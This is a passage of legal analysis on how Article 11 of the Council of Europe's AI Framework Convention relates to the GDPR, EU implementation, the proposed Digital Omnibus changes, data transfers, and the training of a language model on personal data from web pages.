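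The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (12 May 2026) propose four steps for dealing with such risks: identify, assess, mitigate and monitor. The method comes from the impact assessment duty in Convention 108+, but the first step also refers to Articles 11 and 16 of the AI convention. A hospital that wanted to build a chatbot for patients would therefore consider both treaties when identifying risks. It would then assess the model separately from the system around it, because a model that leaks nothing in testing can still expose records once the hospital connects it to patient files. Completing the assessment would not make the project lawful. If no safeguard were sufficient, the hospital should redesign or abandon the system.

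According to PPC Land, a revised draft of 26 August is more specific. Under the draft, developers do not automatically have a legal basis for using data just because it is publicly available on the internet. Chatbots should not keep a persistent memory of users by default. AI agents, which can take actions through other software, should have only the access their task requires, and a person with real authority to stop the agent should review any action with significant or irreversible effects.

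The committee's August draft also covers the right to know the reasoning behind a decision. Some models write out intermediate steps as they work, and a company might offer these to a customer as the explanation. Under the draft, these steps are neither a sufficient explanation nor a reliable record for an audit. If the cleaner's welfare agency used such a model, it would need other evidence of how her data led to the score.

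PPC Land expected the guidelines to reach the committee's plenary in November 2026, but the published agenda did not commit the committee to adopting them at that meeting. Even the final version would not be binding. According to the August draft, the guidelines explain how Convention 108+ applies and add no rights or duties to it. A government could still use them as a standard when deciding what Article 11 requires for chatbots, and a regulator in a Convention 108 country could already use them to interpret the older rules on accuracy, purpose and correction.

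## How Article 11 works alongside the GDPR

Article 11 commits governments and the EU to ensuring that privacy and personal data are protected, while the GDPR imposes duties directly on the organisations that handle personal data. For example, a patient can sue a hospital in Lyon for breaking the GDPR, which the hospital has had to follow since May 2018, but cannot sue it under Article 11.

### What the GDPR supplies

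Article 6 of the GDPR sets conditions for using personal data, which limb (a) does not. An organisation needs one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The welfare agency that scored the cleaner would have to rely mainly on its public task, which needs a basis in law. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks. Using health records and other sensitive data requires a further justification.

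Article 35 of the GDPR would also require the agency to carry out an impact assessment before the scoring began, because the agency would be evaluating people systematically and acting on the results. If the assessment showed a high risk that the agency could not reduce, it would have to consult the data protection authority before scoring anyone.

The GDPR's individual rights correspond to Article 11(b). People can see their data, have mistakes corrected, object to some uses and sometimes have the data erased. These rights also have uses beyond privacy. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

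Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. As under Convention 108+, the welfare agency could argue that its decisions are not solely automated because an investigator is involved. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. If investigators suspended nearly everyone who scored above 80, the cleaner could argue that calculating her score was also an automated decision. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation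 of how an automated assessment used their data, and that a bare formula is not enough.

Every EU country has at least one independent data protection authority, which can inspect an organisation and order it to stop using data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although countries may exempt public bodies. The cleaner could complain to the authority, go to court if the authority did not deal with the complaint, and claim compensation from the agency for any damage.

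The GDPR does not cover all public bodies. Police and prosecutors follow Directive (EU) 2016/680 when they handle data to prevent or prosecute crime, and each member state must write that directive into its own law. EU institutions follow Regulation (EU) 2018/1725. If the welfare agency sent the cleaner's file to the police, the directive would cover their use of it in a criminal investigation. Article 11 applies to all these bodies, subject to the treaty's exceptions.

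The GDPR's territorial scope differs from the description in paragraph 83 of the Explanatory Report, which has it applying to anyone who processes the data of people in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. Under Article 3 of the GDPR, an organisation with no establishment in the EU is generally covered only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A clinic in Montreal that keeps the file of a former patient who has moved to Lisbon does neither. Article 3 also covers processing that the description leaves out. A company established in the EU must follow the GDPR for all the data it processes in the context of that establishment's activities, including data about people who have never been to Europe.

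### How the EU implements the convention

The European Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of the EU approved it on 21 April. Under Article 3 of the Council's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the treaty is implemented in the EU "exclusively" through the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, and other relevant EU law. The decision's preamble lists the GDPR as part of that other law.

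The EU's declaration on private actors, made when it ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, also puts the AI Act before other EU law. The EU will apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors through the AI Act, and other EU law "may also" apply and contribute.

This order is misleading for Article 11, because the AI Act mainly regulates AI systems as products and has few rules of its own on personal data. Its Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR, the police directive and the regulation on EU institutions in place, with narrow special rules for using sensitive data to correct bias and for reusing data in supervised test environments. The GDPR will therefore provide most of the protection that Article 11 requires in the EU, and companies have to follow it whatever the declaration says about the AI Act.

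The AI Act gives a clearer rule in some cases where the GDPR would leave more to case-by-case judgement. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A university in the EU therefore could not use an exam camera that detects students' emotions.

The declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them "in the European Union". This may not include a developer in Spain that sells only to customers outside the EU. The GDPR would still govern the personal data the developer used in training.

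The word "exclusively" appears to rule out separate national laws to implement the treaty, but it does not limit the EU's obligations to other Parties. If the AI Act and the GDPR together left a gap in the protection that Article 11 requires, the EU could not cite its own decision as an excuse.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the treaty as consistent with the GDPR and as a common minimum standard that Parties may exceed. But the Commission negotiated the treaty for the EU, and its proposal covers consistency with data protection law in one paragraph and does not compare the treaty with the GDPR provision by provision.

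The Council's decision also explains why no EU country has signed in its own name. The Council concluded that only the EU has the power to join, because the treaty overlaps so much with EU law. Member states will still have to respect the treaty, since agreements that the EU concludes bind them under EU law. The decision provides for them to become Parties themselves only if the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. In that case, the Commission should propose that they join alongside the EU.

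### Which rule prevails

The GDPR and Article 11 should rarely conflict, because the GDPR is more demanding and Article 22 of the treaty lets Parties grant wider protection than the treaty requires. Article 21 also preserves a Party's obligations under other treaties and the rights that its own laws guarantee. A company therefore could not argue that Article 11, which does not mention erasure, had replaced the GDPR's right to erasure.

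Article 27(2), the EU-law clause, concerns relations between Parties. The Explanatory Report describes it as permitting EU member states to apply EU law among themselves, but under the treaty text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), Parties that are EU members "shall" apply EU rules in their mutual relations. The clause has little effect at present, since no member state is due to become a Party. It also covers other Parties as far as EU rules bind them, so it could matter sooner for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply the GDPR through the European Economic Area agreement.

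Parties that apply EU rules under the clause must still respect the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty still applies in full between them and other parties. If Japan ratified the treaty and then complained that an EU border agency's AI system had exposed Japanese travellers' data, the EU could cite its data protection law as evidence that it had protected the travellers, but it could not claim that EU law had displaced Article 11.

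In EU law, international agreements that the EU has concluded rank above ordinary legislation but below the founding treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 will therefore formally outrank the GDPR once the convention is in force. This may have little practical effect, because the Court of Justice generally tests EU legislation against an international agreement only if the relevant provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise.

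In 2014 the court declined to review an equal treatment directive against the UN disability convention, because that convention's provisions depended on further measures by its parties. Article 11 also requires each Party to "adopt or maintain measures", so the court would probably treat it the same way. The court did hold that the directive should be interpreted consistently with the disability convention as far as possible. Article 11 could similarly influence how the GDPR is read.

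### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The ranking could matter if the EU weakens the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One proposal would have changed the definition of personal data so that information about someone would not count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify them. Suppose a hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sent the records to an AI developer. Under the proposed definition, if the developer had no realistic way to identify the patients, the GDPR would not apply to its use of the records.

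The Court of Justice had already accepted in September 2025 that coded data is not personal data for everyone. The EU's data protection authorities still opposed the proposal. The European Data Protection Supervisor thought it would "significantly narrow" the concept of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. By March 2026, a Council draft had dropped the new definition, along with changes to Article 22, as the digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that keeps the existing definition.

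The same position keeps the Commission's idea of a special rule for AI. A new Article 88bis would allow organisations to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that AI companies often rely on this basis already, but that its use for training has been legally contested. The new article would write this use into law.

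The campaign group noyb goes much further, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the text would make companies' interests prevail automatically over people's rights, even for decades-old chats. The Council added references to the right to object and to organisations' general duties, but noyb replies that both would apply anyway. However, the proposed rule still refers to Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a company to weigh its interest against the individual's. The change is mostly a clarification if that test survives, but noyb's objection is much stronger if the new article replaces it with a presumption in the company's favour.

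These changes were still proposals in early December 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI rule. The Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement. The separate changes to the AI Act, which the Parliament approved in June, have been in force since July 2026.

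Article 11 could not block the GDPR changes now, because the treaty is not in force. International law requires those that have ratified a treaty not to defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force, but a new rule on the legal basis for AI training would hardly do that.

Even after entry into force, Article 11 would be a weak restraint. It relies partly on "applicable" law, so if the EU amended the GDPR, the amended version would apply. Article 21 stops people from using the treaty as a reason to cut back existing rights, but a legislature could still reduce those rights for other reasons. The international minimum in paragraph 126 doesn't help much either, because the EU itself has joined neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, although its member states have joined both.

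The duty to "ensure" protection would still set some minimum. If the EU removed every safeguard for people whose data companies use to train AI, it would breach Article 11 on any plausible reading. The Council's text is probably above that minimum because it keeps the right to object and leaves the supervisory authorities in place. Article 11 might matter more if judges had to decide whether Article 88bis preserves the balancing test, since Article 11 would give them a reason to find that it does.

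The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is a stronger restraint because it contains an explicit right to data protection and outranks both the GDPR and the AI treaty. In 2014 the Court of Justice relied on the Charter to strike down an EU directive that required telecoms companies to store records of their customers' communications.

### Transfers abroad

The Framework Convention has no rule on sending personal data to other countries, but the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, a company may send data outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has decided that the destination offers adequate protection, if the company uses safeguards such as approved contract clauses, or if an exception for a particular situation applies. A country's joining the Convention does not satisfy any of these conditions.

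Under Recital 105 of the GDPR, the Commission should take account of a country's accession to Convention 108 when it assesses whether that country's data protection is adequate. The recital does not mention the AI treaty, which came eight years later. The Commission could still consider the treaty as one of the country's international commitments, but would probably give it less weight than Convention 108, which is far more detailed. A country can obtain an adequacy decision without joining Convention 108, as Japan did in 2019.

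The AI treaty is also weak on government surveillance, the issue that has caused the most trouble for data transfers. In 2020 the Court of Justice invalidated Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending data to companies in the United States, largely because American intelligence agencies could access the data without sufficient limits or remedies for the people concerned. The treaty lets Parties exempt activities that protect national security, so a country's membership would provide little reassurance about such access.

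### A language model in the EU and Ukraine

Suppose a company in Dublin collects billions of web pages to train a language model. One page is a forum post in which a woman in Porto describes her divorce. On another, a man in Lviv complains about his employer. The company trains the model and offers it as a chatbot in the EU and Ukraine.

Because the company is established in Ireland, the GDPR protects both people during collection and training. The treaty's research exception might cover some of the work before release, but the GDPR has no general exemption for unreleased models. The company would probably rely on legitimate interests, since it could not realistically ask everyone for consent.

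The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained how to apply this basis to AI in Opinion 28/2024. The Irish authority had requested the opinion, which the board adopted in December 2024. The Dublin company would have to pass a test with three steps:

1. It must have a lawful interest that is real and clearly stated. Developing a chatbot can qualify.
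2. It must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could build the chatbot with less personal data, it would fail this step.
3. Its interest must not be outweighed by those of the people in the data. The woman in Porto might expect strangers to read her post, but not expect a company to train a model on it.

Safeguards can affect the third step. The company could avoid sites with especially sensitive content, respect websites' requests not to collect their pages, and let people opt out before training. Health or other sensitive data in the posts would need a separate justification under Article 9 of the GDPR.

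The board also said that a model is not necessarily anonymous just because it does not store its training data as ordinary text. The developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through prompts, is insignificant. If users could get the chatbot to reproduce the Lviv man's complaint with his name, the company could not treat the model as anonymous.

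If the company had trained the model unlawfully, the Irish authority could fine it or order it to delete some of the training data or, in a serious case, the model itself. Another business that used the model would have to make appropriate checks on how the company had developed it. If the model were truly anonymous, however, the GDPR would not apply to its later operation unless users or businesses put new personal data into it.

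Courts have begun to apply the legitimate interest test to AI training. In May 2025 a German appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, but its ruling came in an urgent proceeding and did not settle the question for the whole EU. Article 88bis would make it easier for the Dublin company to rely on legitimate interests too, though the dispute over the balancing test would remain.

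The man in Lviv could complain to the Irish authority even though he lives outside the EU. But if a Ukrainian firm obtained a copy of the model and ran its own chatbot only for people in Ukraine, the GDPR would not normally apply to that firm, and he would have to rely on Ukraine's data protection law and Convention 108. If the model contained personal data, sending it to the firm could be a transfer under the GDPR. The Dublin company would then need contract clauses or another valid basis for the transfer, and Ukraine's signature of the AI treaty would not provide one.

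Once the AI treaty is in force, the EU would be answerable to other Parties for protecting the woman in Porto, and would cite the GDPR as evidence that it does so. If Ukraine had also ratified, its declaration would give it more freedom in how it dealt with the Ukrainian firm's chatbot than with a ministry in Kyiv that used the same model to answer questions about benefits.
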